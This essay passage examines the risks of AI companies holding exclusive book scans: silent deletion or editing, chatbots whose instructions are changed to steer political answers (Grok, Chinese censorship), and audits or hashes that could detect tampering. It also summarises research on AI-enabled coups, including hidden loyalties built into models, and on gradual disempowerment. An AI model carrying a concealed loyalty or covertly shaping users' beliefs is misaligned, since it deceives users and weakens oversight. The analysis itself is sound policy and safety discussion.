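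None of these changes required a text that other developers lacked. xAI changed its instructions, and China used its authority over the companies that run chatbots. This supports the view that influence over beliefs comes mainly from having many users and deciding what the product tells them. A state can go further than a company because it also controls publishers, libraries and the web within its borders. It can make a well-documented event nearly impossible for its residents to look up, even though many copies of the evidence survive abroad.

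### When nothing remains to check against

Outsiders could recognize all these distortions because they had other sources about South Africa, Putin and 1989. The strongest reason to worry about exclusive texts is that readers would have no other sources to check. Goldin warns that people would have to trust whatever a system told them about a book that survived only inside it. Errors could spread even if a chatbot were neither persuasive nor popular. If it names the wrong suspect in the mill fire, a single historian who repeats the error can put it into the published record, where later writers and other chatbots will find it.

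Checking an AI summary for accuracy requires access to its source. The conclusion in the title of *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) could not have been reached without the original stories. If the publishers had destroyed them, the researchers could have judged only whether the summaries sounded plausible.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by asking a chatbot the same questions at intervals and looking for changes in its answers. This would work for a change like Grok's. An auditor who asked about the mill fire every month might notice that the chatbot had stopped mentioning the owner's son, but could not tell whether the company had suppressed the truth or corrected a mistake. The auditor would also be unlikely to ask about a chapter nobody remembered.

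Goldin's claim that nothing survives to show a book existed is too strong for most of the books AI companies buy. A book with an ISBN usually appears in publishers' lists, library catalogues and booksellers' records, and the scanning crews log it too. These records can prove that a book existed and perhaps who bought it, but not what it contained. They are less likely to exist for a book like the mill town's history if the society never registered it.

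How much this argument matters in practice depends on how many last copies companies have destroyed. Judging by evidence from the book trade, they have probably destroyed few. The harm is serious for each book involved, but it seems to affect a small share of books.

### Silent deletion and surviving copies

Demand Progress Education Fund's letter contrasts a printed book, which "resists retroactive editing", with a private database, from which a company could silently delete a work. The contrast is accurate, but a deletion affects the historical record only if no independent copy survives. If 75 libraries hold a title, a company that deletes its scan loses its own copy, and everyone else can still get the text.

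A few library copies are enough to make permanent loss unlikely. Suppose each copy has a 30 per cent chance of being discarded or lost to damage over the next 50 years. The chance of losing every copy is then 9 per cent with two copies and about 0.24 per cent (0.3⁵) with five. The true risk for five copies is higher, because libraries often discard the same unpopular titles at the same time. So the letter's warning is reasonable for books that one or two libraries hold, and strongest for books that no library holds.

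A surviving copy also protects readers only if someone can reach it and thinks to compare it with the chatbot's answer. Suppose the only library copy of the mill town's history were 500 miles away. The company could no longer destroy the record, but almost everyone who asked about the fire would still accept the chatbot's version. The copy would matter when somebody disputed that version, for example in a court case or a new book about the town.

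Companies could make secret alterations detectable at little cost by publishing a hash of each scan, a short code computed from the file that would change if even one letter did. Anyone who later obtained the file could recalculate the code and see whether the company had edited the file. A hash cannot restore a deleted chapter, so depositing a sealed copy with a national library would be safer. But American companies may hesitate to deposit copies without a change in the law, because Judge Alsup's ruling in Anthropic's favour relied partly on the fact that the company had not passed its scans on.

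### Data in theories of concentrated power

Researchers who study how AI could concentrate power mostly give exclusive data a small role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable systems. Its chapters on risks to society as a whole cover jobs and human autonomy but not market concentration. It places influence and manipulation under malicious use, beside cyberattacks and biological weapons, which puts the emphasis on people who misuse AI. The first edition, from January 2025, had a section on market concentration, which stressed the high cost of building a leading model.

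Two of the contributors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had earlier written *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Jan Kulveit and others. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions could drift away from human interests without anyone planning it. This could happen even if a hundred companies had identical training data, because the cause is how much work and cultural production people hand over to AI.

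Two other contributors, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden, about how a small group could deliberately seize power. They identify three dangers: AI workforces that obey a single leader, hidden loyalties that developers build into models, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. In their account, computing power matters a lot because it determines how many AI workers the group can run, while a private archive of books would add little. The Grok episodes are a weak version of a hidden loyalty, since a few people changed how a widely used system treated a political subject. A loyalty trained into the weights would be harder to find than one written in the instructions.

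Vincent and colleagues focus on information, but more on public information than on private archives. They fear concentration, and call its extreme form a "capital singularity", in which very few actors hold most of the money, information and market power. Secrecy helps such companies because it lets them sell inventions while keeping some of the underlying knowledge private. They argue that open models may not be enough to prevent such concentration, because making money from an open model also takes capital.

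A developer's influence over everyday beliefs seems to depend more on how many people use its models than on exclusive access to text, and developers with exclusive text do not necessarily have more users. In Pew's survey, 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT, about a quarter used Gemini, and about one in ten or fewer used Grok or Claude. OpenAI built the largest audience without owning a social platform, while xAI, which can train on X's posts, has one of the smallest.
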